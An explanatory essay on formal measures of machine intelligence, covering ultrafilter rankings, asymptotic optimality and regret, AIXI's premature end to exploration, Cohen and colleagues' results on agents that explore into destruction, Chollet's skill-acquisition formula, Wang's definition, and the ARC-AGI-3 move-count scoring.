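With a finite number of voters, these rules always produce a dictator, a single environment that determines every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a bad measure because, for any agent, one can build another that replays the first agent's moves in that environment. The two would tie, although the copy ignores everything it observes. With infinitely many voters, some ultrafilters, called free, have no dictator. Under these, no finite group of environments can determine a comparison, whereas a finite group determines almost the entire Legg–Hutter score.

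Alexander proves that any two agents are either tied or ranked, and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Other theorems concern "teams", such as one that follows agent A if its first observation is an even number and agent B if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart in another, the first team is more intelligent than the second. This proof depends on ignoring margins. If margins counted, A could rank above its counterpart because of huge wins in environments that start with an odd number, where the team never uses A, even if A did slightly worse in those that start with an even number.

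A more general team waits until its two members, A and B, would act differently and then uses a fixed rule to choose which one to follow from then on. Such a team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, because it behaves like A in one set of environments and like B in all the others, and one of those two sets must be a winning bloc.

Other results concern "quitters", agents that stop trying once they have earned a certain amount. If environments never give negative rewards and inaction earns nothing, quitting cannot make an agent more intelligent. If environments can give negative rewards, a quitter may avoid later losses. Alexander concludes that in that case the ranking should depend on how much risk we are willing to accept.

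These comparisons ignore margins but still count the learning period, because each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward. In the two-lever box, the quick learner earns more than the slow learner whichever lever gives the reward, so it wins both votes. It would also win both in a box with 100,000 pulls, where the two totals are almost equal. Alexander notes that his basic definition works with any meaning of "outperform", so environments could vote on long-run reward per step instead, and the two learners would tie. That would require environments whose total reward keeps growing, but he excludes such environments.

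Alexander lets the choice of ultrafilter determine how the timing of rewards counts. That choice could favour, for example, environments whose rewards taper off. But it has been proved that nobody can write down a specific free ultrafilter, so the method cannot rank two actual agents. He also considers it unsuitable for people, because it assumes that an agent starts every environment in the same condition, whereas chess ratings allow for players who improve from game to game.

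### Asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality is a more direct way to judge final behaviour. It compares an agent with one that knows the environment and takes over from the agent's current position. In symbols, a policy π is asymptotically optimal in a set of environments if, for every environment μ in the set,

**V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h gets longer**

V(π, μ, h) is the policy's expected future reward after history h, and V\*(μ, h) is the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve from that point. Both values discount later rewards, and Leike rescales the values at each step so that they don't shrink to zero just because time has passed.

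Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero with probability 1, while weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over all steps so far. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two levers, one of which pays a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The strong version requires the probability that the agent pulls the better lever to approach 1, but the weak version requires only that the proportion of pulls on that lever approach 1. An agent that always pulls the better lever except on pulls 10, 100, 1,000 and so on meets the weak requirement but not the strong one, because it never stops making mistakes.

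If the original two-lever box allowed endless pulls, the quick learner and the slow learner would both be strongly asymptotically optimal. The fixed agent would not be, because it would keep pulling left in the box where only the right lever gives a reward.

Asymptotic optimality, regret and Bayes-optimality use different comparisons:

| Standard | Compared with | Counted from | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
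| Asymptotic optimality | An agent that knows the environment | The agent's current position | The gap in expected future reward shrinks to zero in every environment |
| Sublinear regret | An agent that knows the environment | The first step | The average loss per step shrinks to zero |
| Bayes-optimality | Other policies, given the same initial beliefs | The first step | The average reward across environments is as high as possible |

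A regret bound can also specify how fast an agent must learn, which asymptotic optimality does not. According to Leike, the worst-case regret for a bandit with k levers and m pulls grows at least in proportion to √(km). For two levers, ignoring a constant factor, this is about 14 after 100 pulls and 141 after 10,000. If an agent achieves this rate, its average loss per pull falls from about 0.14 to 0.014.

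The starting point matters most when a mistake is permanent. In the environments where the first action leads to heaven or hell, an agent that chooses hell gets 1 less reward at every step than one that chose heaven, so its regret grows forever. It is still asymptotically optimal, because no agent could do better from hell. Cohen and colleagues accept that, under this definition, an agent in a trap is finally acting optimally.

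Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average also has sublinear regret. An environment is recoverable if, over time, even the worst possible start takes away less and less of the future reward available to an agent that then switches to the best policy. The theorem also requires some conditions on discounting, including that the agent's planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

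### Why AIXI can stop exploring too soon

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score but is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action always giving 0, 25% to it giving 1 from the start, and 25% spread over all later starting steps. It discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step.

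At first, exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries the uncertain action once and returns to the safe one if it fails, it can expect a rescaled value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. But if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never pay. Trying again would be worth at most about 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal agent plays safe from then on. If the action starts paying 1 at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and keeps earning half of what it could.

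The agent makes no error of reasoning here, since its decision was the best one given its beliefs. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that if the set of environments includes all the computable ones, no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal, whatever its initial beliefs. The failure, which Orseau calls the "good enough effect", therefore doesn't depend on an unusual universal machine like the one that gives AIXI a dogmatic prior.

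Other agents do meet the standard, including one that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. An environment that fits the evidence always has some chance of being picked, so the agent keeps testing possibilities that AIXI would abandon. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment in the set.

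This persistence can sacrifice a lot of reward. In another of Leike's examples, one lever is known to give a reward of 1 − ε, where ε is small. One of n other levers gives 1 and the rest give 0. If ε is small enough, Thompson sampling tries about n/2 levers before it finds the best one, while a Bayes-optimal agent with a suitable discount rate keeps pulling the known lever. With 1,000 other levers and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses a total reward of 1 over 1,000 pulls, and Thompson sampling loses about 500. Thompson sampling needs roughly 500,000 pulls to make up the difference. A score based on final behaviour still ranks Thompson sampling higher, because it ends up getting 0.001 more reward per pull.

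### Four pulls or a billion

The slow learner in the two-lever box needs four pulls to settle on the right lever. Another agent might alternate between the levers for a billion pulls before settling on it. In an endless box, any score based only on behaviour in the limit would rate the two agents equal. The score would be the same even if the second agent were trying every possible strategy in turn, which Legg and Hutter regard as a poor sign of intelligence.

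No finite test can establish how an agent behaves in the limit, because the agent could later do better or worse than it has so far. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to measure real agents. A deadline would make the standard testable, but learning speed would then count again.

It is also hard to find a deadline that suits every environment. Researchers often ask for a guarantee that an agent will probably be close to optimal within a certain number of steps, and that this number grows only moderately as the required accuracy increases. Leike says this is impossible in general environments. For instance, the reward could be behind a password that takes a billion steps to guess. Such guarantees need a narrower set of environments, so the examiner has to decide which to leave out.

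There is therefore a stronger case for ignoring errors during a short period of adjustment than during the whole learning period. Averaging over many environments already removes much of the luck from early moves, as it does in the two-lever box. An examiner can also allow practice rounds, so that unfamiliarity with the rules doesn't affect the result. With either remedy, a measure can still distinguish an agent that learns in four pulls from one that needs a billion.

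### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

An agent that has to become optimal in every computable environment can never stop exploring, and this is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens to such agents. It has two main assumptions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance.
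- The real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, after some point, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer seriously harm itself.

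The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent has pressed a red switch nine times without benefit and decides never to press it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to this point but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth press. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in. If it never presses the switch again, it falls short of the optimum forever in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. It has to press a tenth time, and the same reasoning applies to every later press.

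If each press carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Over infinitely many presses, its chance of survival is zero. The no-heaven assumption matters because an agent already getting almost the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by leaving the switch alone. Cohen and colleagues add that the agents already known to be asymptotically optimal also have zero chance of surviving indefinitely, even without this assumption.

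Weak asymptotic optimality offers only a little more protection. Under this condition, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a steady share of the agent's time.

The paper recalls that one author, as a child, wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, even though he might be missing out on a lifetime of flying. The paper draws the same lesson about AIXI, whose decision to stop exploring looks reasonable when exploration can be fatal. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't cover an agent whose designers have safely ruled out some environments. But it does show that perfect final behaviour in every computable environment is a questionable ideal for intelligence, because an agent can meet it by destroying itself, as long as it could do no better afterwards.

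One response is to consider only environments where an agent can recover from every mistake, as much reinforcement learning research does. Cohen and colleagues warn that agents designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, because the assumption excludes the possibility of catastrophic failure.

They propose that an agent should aim to perform at least as well as a mentor, who could be a human, instead of aiming for the best possible behaviour. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment where mistakes can be permanent and the mentor is weak, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its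 guarantee still concerns long-run performance, and its safety depends on whether the mentor avoids disasters.

### Do regret bounds belong in a definition of intelligence?

Permanent mistakes are also a problem for regret bounds, which count losses from the first step. Vanessa Kosoy discussed this problem in an online forum. Her research programme, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), uses learning theory to study how to make AI systems act on their users' values.

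Kosoy's example resembles Hutter's pair of heaven and hell environments. The agent faces a panel with two buttons and goes to hell if it presses neither within a minute. A set of environments is "learnable" if some agent can achieve sublinear regret in all of them. No learnable set can contain both versions of the panel, so Kosoy asked what assumption should rule out one or both.

The other participant would keep both, and holds that an agent facing the panel should do as well as it can given its beliefs, as AIXI does, even though this doesn't guarantee success in every environment. On this view, asymptotic optimality may suit limited problems but not decisions that steer a civilisation.

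Kosoy considered scoring agents only on their behaviour. Intelligence would then mean coming close to Bayes-optimality, and regret bounds would be useful for other purposes, such as guaranteeing that an AI system learns human values. But she thought this was probably the wrong approach, partly because she suspected, without proof, that agents with limited computing power can approach Bayes-optimality in some learnable sets of environments but not in general.

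Her other reason comes from evolution. Intelligent animals outcompete animals that rely on instinct, and general intelligence evolved in a fairly narrow range of environments. Both facts are easier to explain if intelligence works in most environments than if it works only on average across a huge collection of them. In a reply to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she goes further and says that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural set of initial beliefs.

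The other participant answered that evolution could have produced animals that work roughly like AIXI. Evolution generates many sets of initial beliefs, plenty of them simple, and selects those that do well in our world, so a good fit is no coincidence. Kosoy agreed that this explains how an animal could come to have suitable beliefs, but thought it left open why any simple set of beliefs does well in our world, at least for agents with limited computing power.

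Kosoy also objected to what she called "Bayesian paranoia", the kind of fear that a dogmatic prior produces, as when an agent never lifts its left arm in case this sends it to hell. She suspected that rationality includes a degree of optimism, and pointed out that early experimenters with electricity and magnetism didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. Their success is weak evidence that optimism is a good general rule, since nobody would be around to discuss it if an experiment had ended the world. The theorem about asymptotically optimal agents shows how badly unlimited optimism can turn out.

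Neither side showed that the other's definition fails, and Kosoy presented much of her case as intuition. She also identified a difficulty for her own approach. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven. There is now one environment instead of two, and even an agent that knows everything about it except how the coin will land can't do better than chance. The expected regret is therefore zero whichever button the agent presses. The buttons and odds are the same as before, so the agent's regret depends on whether we treat the uncertainty as part of the environment or as the agent's own ignorance.

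## Scoring how fast an agent learns

On a third view, skill is the product of intelligence, and a measure should score how efficiently an agent acquires skill. A program may play a game well because engineers wrote good rules for it, or because it practised for longer than a human lifetime. We can tell little from its play about whether it could learn a different game. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of machine intelligence, warns that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill for a system, which hides how well the system generalises.

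*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), is the best-known formal statement of this view. It defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising beyond them. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent.

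### The terms of Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, which is a procedure for doing a task. The learner builds this program from examples and feedback during training, and the program then runs alone during the test. The test results show how much skill the program has, but not how efficiently the learner reached that level of skill.

The scope is the set of tasks the examiner averages over. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment and give simpler ones more weight. Chollet lets the examiner choose the tasks and their weights, so a score is always relative to a particular scope.

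The other terms are amounts of information. Chollet takes the shortest program that does the task well enough, here called S, and works out where the information in it came from. H(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, in bits. H(S | X) is the number of extra bits needed to produce S given X.

Built-in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors, is the share of S that the learner has at the start:

**P = [H(S) − H(S | learner at start)] / H(S)**

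A learner with no useful knowledge has a P of 0, and one that already has the whole solution has a P of 1. P is the same whether the knowledge came from an engineer, evolution or earlier training.

Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives, added up over all the steps of training:

**E = Σ [H(S | learner now) − H(S | learner now, new data)] / H(S)**

A thousand photographs of cats add nothing to a chess learner's experience, and neither does repeating a lesson it has already learned. If it hasn't learned the lesson, the repetition counts as more experience because the content is still new to it.

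Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that remains unexplained after training:

**GD = H(S | best training solution, learner at start) / H(S)**

The "best training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If an exam repeats the homework, a program that handles the homework also handles the exam, so the difficulty is zero. The difficulty is higher for a driver who has practised only on dry roads and is tested on ice.

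Each task then contributes:

**task score = value × skill × expected [GD / (P + E)]**

The value is the weight the examiner gives the task, and the skill is the level the learner must reach. The expectation averages over the courses of training the learner might go through, weighted by their probability. A course that leaves the learner below the required level adds nothing. The final score is the average over all tasks in the scope.

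### Three learners with equal skill

Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task has 100 bits, and set the value and the required skill to 1. Three learners all reach the required level:

| Learner | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Repeater | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Prepared learner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

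The novice starts with 10 of the 100 bits and gets 40 more from its lessons. It has to supply the remaining 50 by generalising. The repeater has the same starting knowledge and lessons, but it learns nothing the first time and needs all the lessons again, which doubles its experience. The prepared learner starts with half the solution and needs only 30 more bits.

The prepared learner therefore learned the task from the least new information and still has the lowest score. Its head start lowers its score in two ways, by raising the denominator and by leaving less to generalise. An employer who needs the task done soon would prefer this learner to the other two, but Chollet's formula measures how much a learner achieved beyond what it was given. A system that starts with the whole solution scores zero on the task, although under the Legg–Hutter formula it would receive full reward from the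 first cycle.

An agent's score depends heavily on when the measure starts counting experience. Of the two agents from the beginning, one needed ten minutes to learn a game and the other needed ten years. If counting starts with the first lesson, all of the ten-year learner's repeated lessons count as experience and its score is low. If counting starts once both have finished learning and are in the same internal state, they have the same built-in knowledge and therefore the same score. The formula lowers an agent's score for the knowledge it brings to the test, regardless of how long that knowledge took to acquire.

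It also measures how efficiently an agent uses information, which is different from how fast it learns. In the two-lever box, both learners find out from their first pull which lever gives a reward, and there is nothing else to learn. If the slow learner remembers the result, its next three pulls add nothing to its experience, and it gets the same score as the quick learner. Chollet mentions time, computing, energy and risk as other factors that a measure of efficiency could include, but the formula leaves them out.

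### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also puts learning at the centre but makes limited resources part of the definition. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

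"Insufficient" covers three conditions. The system has limited processing power and memory, new tasks can arrive at any moment and lose value if they wait, and the tasks can be about anything. An emergency dispatcher works under roughly these conditions, since nobody can predict the next call or spend an hour researching it. Wang requires more than limited resources because a system could cope with limits by accepting only tasks it can already do.

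Wang uses "adaptation" to mean change within the lifetime of a single system in response to its own experience, which excludes evolution. He counts the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has adapted even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. Chollet, by contrast, gives credit only if the learner reaches the required skill.

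Wang treats intelligence as the opposite of a constant ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. In his view, intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes, but slowly enough for the past to be a guide. In a stable environment a fixed procedure is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one neither approach works.

Wang gives two arguments against equating intelligence with the ability to solve problems. First, an IQ test indirectly measures learning in people, because they start life with similar problem-solving abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. The same inference fails for computers, because engineers can build or train a system to do well in an IQ test and nothing else. Second, AI is commonly defined as whatever solves problems that only the human mind can solve, but a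 problem stops fitting that description as soon as a program solves it.

He also rejects Legg and Hutter's view that limits on computing have no place in a definition. As far as he knows, every intelligence test has an explicit or implicit time limit. People also don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which he says is basically what AIXI does. This fairly describes how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent", but it doesn't show that they are right to use it that way.

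Wang considers one system more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. But he gives no rule for combining these criteria, so his definition cannot yet rank two systems when one adapts more efficiently and the other acquires knowledge in more forms. He also doubts that a fixed set of problems could test these abilities. The definition can still guide the design of a system, as it does for his reasoning program, NARS, which acquires most of its skills from experience.

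The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's paper in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the ability to solve tasks deserves a larger role than Wang gives it. Wang's definition would still count the attempts of an agent that kept adjusting but never became good at anything, which would support their point. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, discusses how McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition doesn't mention learning, so an ability counts equally whether a system learned it or always had it.

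### ARC-AGI-3: counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and its tests try to put Chollet's idea into practice. The earlier versions use puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A correct answer doesn't show how the solver found it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

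The new test consists of 135 small games, or environments. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 110 private for scoring. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the aim. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

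The designers tried to limit the knowledge a player needs to what psychologists call Core Knowledge. Players have to understand that objects persist, that shapes can have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for one program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar.

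Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solved them all. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by their number of moves and used a middle result, such as the third best of five, as the baseline. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, so matching the baseline on every level is probably harder than matching the average tester.

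The score for a level compares the baseline number of moves, h, with the number the AI system used, a:

**level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²**

A system that needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves because otherwise a system that took twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from distorting the result.

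Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. If a system completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of moves and then gets stuck, it scores 25% on levels with a combined weight of 6, which comes to 10% for the game. A system cannot score more for a game than the weighted share of the levels it completed, which is 40% in this case. The final result is the average over all games.

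When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. A system that matched the human baseline on the tutorial level of every game and then stopped would have scored 6.7%. These results apply only to those models, not to later ones.

The foundation also stops a system when it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level, because long runs cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible. A level solved in five times the median number of moves scores 4%, which is small on a scale up to 100% but larger than any of the launch scores. We can't tell from those scores alone whether a model would have solved a level very slowly or not at all.

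### Which parts of the past count

The benchmark counts one part of an agent's learning history, which is every move it makes during the test, whether to find out the rules or to win. In the two-lever box, this would give different scores to the learners that Chollet's information measure treats alike. Suppose a level ended once the player had settled on the right lever, and the baseline was the quick learner's single exploratory pull. The slow learner, with four pulls, would score (1/4)², or about 6%.

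Only the agent's moves count, not changes inside it. A system may reason for an hour between two moves, call its own tools or rehearse several plans without adding to the total. The foundation shows the cost of each run on a separate axis of its leaderboard and leaves it out of the score. It argues that counting only moves penalises blind trial and error, limits exposure to hazards and allows a direct comparison with people. Wang would object that a system with enough computing power can simulate thousands of possibilities for each move and still look efficient. If Sunehag's distinction between grind and grasp is applied here, such a system could score well by grinding between moves, without grasping the task.

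Training before the test doesn't affect the score either. A model that has read much of the internet and one that has read a single book would get the same score for the same moves. Human testers also bring decades of experience with objects, tools and often video games, and the baseline isn't adjusted for this. The benchmark therefore measures only part of Chollet's formula, because it estimates the amount of new experience by counting moves but doesn't measure built-in knowledge.

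### The problem of prior knowledge

Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying built-in knowledge is impractical. His formula requires the Kolmogorov complexity of a solution, which no algorithm can compute exactly, and the complexity of that solution given a complete description of the learner. This would mean working out how much of the solution is already in a neural network's billions of weights, or, for a person, fully describing the brain.

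The choice of universal machine is a problem here too, because switching machines can change a complexity by a fixed number of bits. A difference of 50 bits hardly affects the shares for a million-bit solution, but for the 100-bit solution in the example above, it could make the prepared learner count as a novice. Tests tend to use tasks that people can learn in a few minutes, and many of these may have short solutions.

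Chollet proposes comparing only systems that share the same assumed knowledge, and stating what that knowledge is. For comparisons with people, he chooses Core Knowledge, because humans appear to have it from birth or soon after. This makes the comparison fairer, but it controls what the tasks require, not what the test-takers know. Additional knowledge gives a test-taker an advantage unless it is useless for the tasks, so the designers depend on the tasks being new and secret.

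The earlier ARC tests show how this protection can weaken. A developer can have a model invent large numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training covers so many kinds of puzzle that a supposedly new one is no longer very new. The foundation believes something like this has happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that exposure.

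For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones and never reports scores on the public set. Its official leaderboard also excludes harnesses, which are software around a model that supplies it with strategies or tools. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. The model could evidently see the grid, use the controls and win when given the right human strategy, so nearly all of the skill in that game came from the people who had worked out what to do. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

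Excluding harnesses means that the system being tested is whatever sits behind the developer's own interface, and that changes over time. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique for prompting a language model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Once a developer has built a strategy into the model, the benchmark counts it as the model's own ability. This makes sense for a buyer, but in a measure of skill gained per unit of built-in knowledge, it means that the same strategy is counted as help one year and not the next.

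Experience is hard to measure as well. One frame in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, so it holds up to 16,384 bits of raw data. Perhaps only one bit of information in it matters, such as whether a door has opened. Chollet's definition counts the relevant bits, which an examiner can't identify without knowing what the learner already understands. Counting moves avoids this problem, but a move that reveals the aim of the game then counts the same as one that bumps into a wall.

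In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for scientific concepts and asks that the words in a definition mean the same thing for humans and for AI systems. "Memory" fails this requirement because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person, and Chen considers "learn well" too vague to compare them. "Experience" seems open to the same objection. It can refer to a childhood, a collection of text or forty moves in a game, so a score that divides by experience depends on which of these the examiner uses.

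### Fast at which stage?

Even with perfect accounting, an agent's learning speed depends on the level of skill it has to reach. Suppose Ana and Ben take up the same language. Ana can hold a simple conversation after 10 hours and is fluent after 2,000. Ben needs 40 hours to hold a simple conversation but is fluent after 1,000. Ana learns four times as fast as Ben if the standard is simple conversation, but Ben learns twice as fast as Ana if the standard is fluency.

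Chollet's formula deals with this by including the required level of skill, which the examiner must choose. Ana and Ben show that the ranking can depend on that choice. An examiner could average over many levels, but would then have to decide how much each level counts. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest level each system can reach. There, a learner that stops early at a modest level may look efficient next to one that goes on to master the task, although the formula multiplies by skill to offset this.

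ARC-AGI-3 makes this decision by giving later levels more weight. Take a game with five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. One system needs 20 moves for each of the first two levels and 10 for each of the others. Another needs 10 for each of the first three and 20 for each of the last two. Both use 70 moves in total, but the slow starter scores 85% and the slow finisher 55%. The foundation chose these weights because an agent can sometimes pass the easy levels by chance, while the later ones usually require a fuller understanding of the game. This is sensible for a test of understanding, but it also means that slow learning at the start lowers the score less than slow play later. An examiner who mainly wanted to measure how quickly an agent learns the basics of a new game would give the early levels more weight.

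Learning speed can still be scored despite this objection, since final skill also varies with the task and the length of the test. An efficiency score does need a stated level of skill, just as the Legg–Hutter score needs a stated universal machine. Reporting the whole learning curve would avoid choosing a level, but would leave some pairs of agents unranked.

### Is learning speed all of intelligence?

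One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls Chollet's definition a good step but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. The speaker does find it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it allows someone to be intelligent in other ways, for example by making good use of what they learned slowly.

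Chen treats learning as one of several things that a definition of intelligence should explain. He compares six candidate definitions, including reward maximisation, adaptation and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on prediction. He proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A fast learner would then be intelligent because its predictions improve quickly, and an experienced doctor would be intelligent because her predictions are already good. The doctor would have little intelligence under Chollet's definition unless she could still learn new tasks efficiently.

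Judging a system by its skill and judging it by how fast it learns can lead to opposite conclusions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups definitions of artificial general intelligence by what they count as an achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing paid labour or acquiring skills efficiently. He considers the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only the performance-based definitions support the claim. His evidence on skill acquisition includes the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, which solved 24% of the private puzzles.

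That evidence is now old, and Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, so his verdict on any particular system is limited evidence. His more lasting point is that two definitions can both include the phrase "human-level" and measure different things. More test results won't settle a disagreement between someone who counts completed tasks and someone who counts the experience it took to learn them, because the two would have to agree on what the score is for.

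Legg and Hutter would say that speed needs no separate score, because an agent that learns faster starts collecting reward earlier and so already ranks higher. This is true wherever early reward is available, and with this approach we don't have to measure what an agent knew beforehand. But quick learning and prior knowledge both raise total reward. If the three learners in the table collected reward for each correct answer from the first lesson, the prepared learner could easily come first, and we couldn't tell from its total that it had started with half the solution.

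## A minimal reward, with learning measured separately

McCane replaces the single total with two numbers, one for how well an agent does and one for how quickly it improves. The proposal starts from the complaint that the reward in the Legg–Hutter measure comes from outside.

The formula has symbols for the agent and the environment but none for the goal. Legg and Hutter treat the goal as implicit in the environment, which supplies the reward. Hibbard justifies this by pointing out that if every agent used its own scale of success, an agent that gave itself full marks for everything would get the highest score. Taking the reward from the environment prevents this, but someone still has to decide what the environment rewards. McCane asks whether that decision must be arbitrary or whether there is a canonical choice, roughly one that follows from the environment itself.

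In a room with a lamp and a locked door, nothing determines whether lighting the lamp or opening the door should earn a point. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing by treating the two cases as separate environments and counting both. Similarly, according to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI considers every computable reward function and treats simpler ones as more likely. Because nobody picks a single goal, the outside influence is weaker than McCane's summary suggests, but it remains in how the goals are weighted. If the universal machine has a short description for "lamp on" and a long one for "door open", lighting the lamp counts for more.

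The list of environments also includes rooms that reward the opposite. Leike and Hutter note that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. An agent that reliably keeps the lamp off has to understand the switch as well as one that reliably turns it on, and only the reward determines which of them succeeds.

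The reward could instead come from inside the agent. Chen considers a version based on the free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, in which an agent's reward is how much it reduces its own surprise. He objects that internal rewards can explain what an agent did but don't allow direct measurement. McCane derives the reward from the environment, which avoids this problem if the derivation works.

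### Five properties and a choice of resource

McCane calls the new measure intervention complexity and attributes five properties to it: environment-derivedness, universality, minimality, sensitivity and achievement preference. The paper's abstract lists these properties without defining them. McCane writes there that the reward needs no "external normative input", which is presumably what environment-derivedness means, and regards the result as a universal reward.

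In the ordinary sense, a minimal reward contains nothing beyond what the goal needs. But "minimal" could also mean having the shortest description, and the two can differ. A goal such as "keep the patient healthy" may need a long description with nothing superfluous in it. Arguments about minimal rewards in the ordinary sense therefore don't automatically apply to McCane's formal condition.

Intervention complexity depends on a resource function, written ρ (rho), which specifies which resource to count. McCane's examples are program length, execution time and energy. Each resource has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and gives its own canonical reward.

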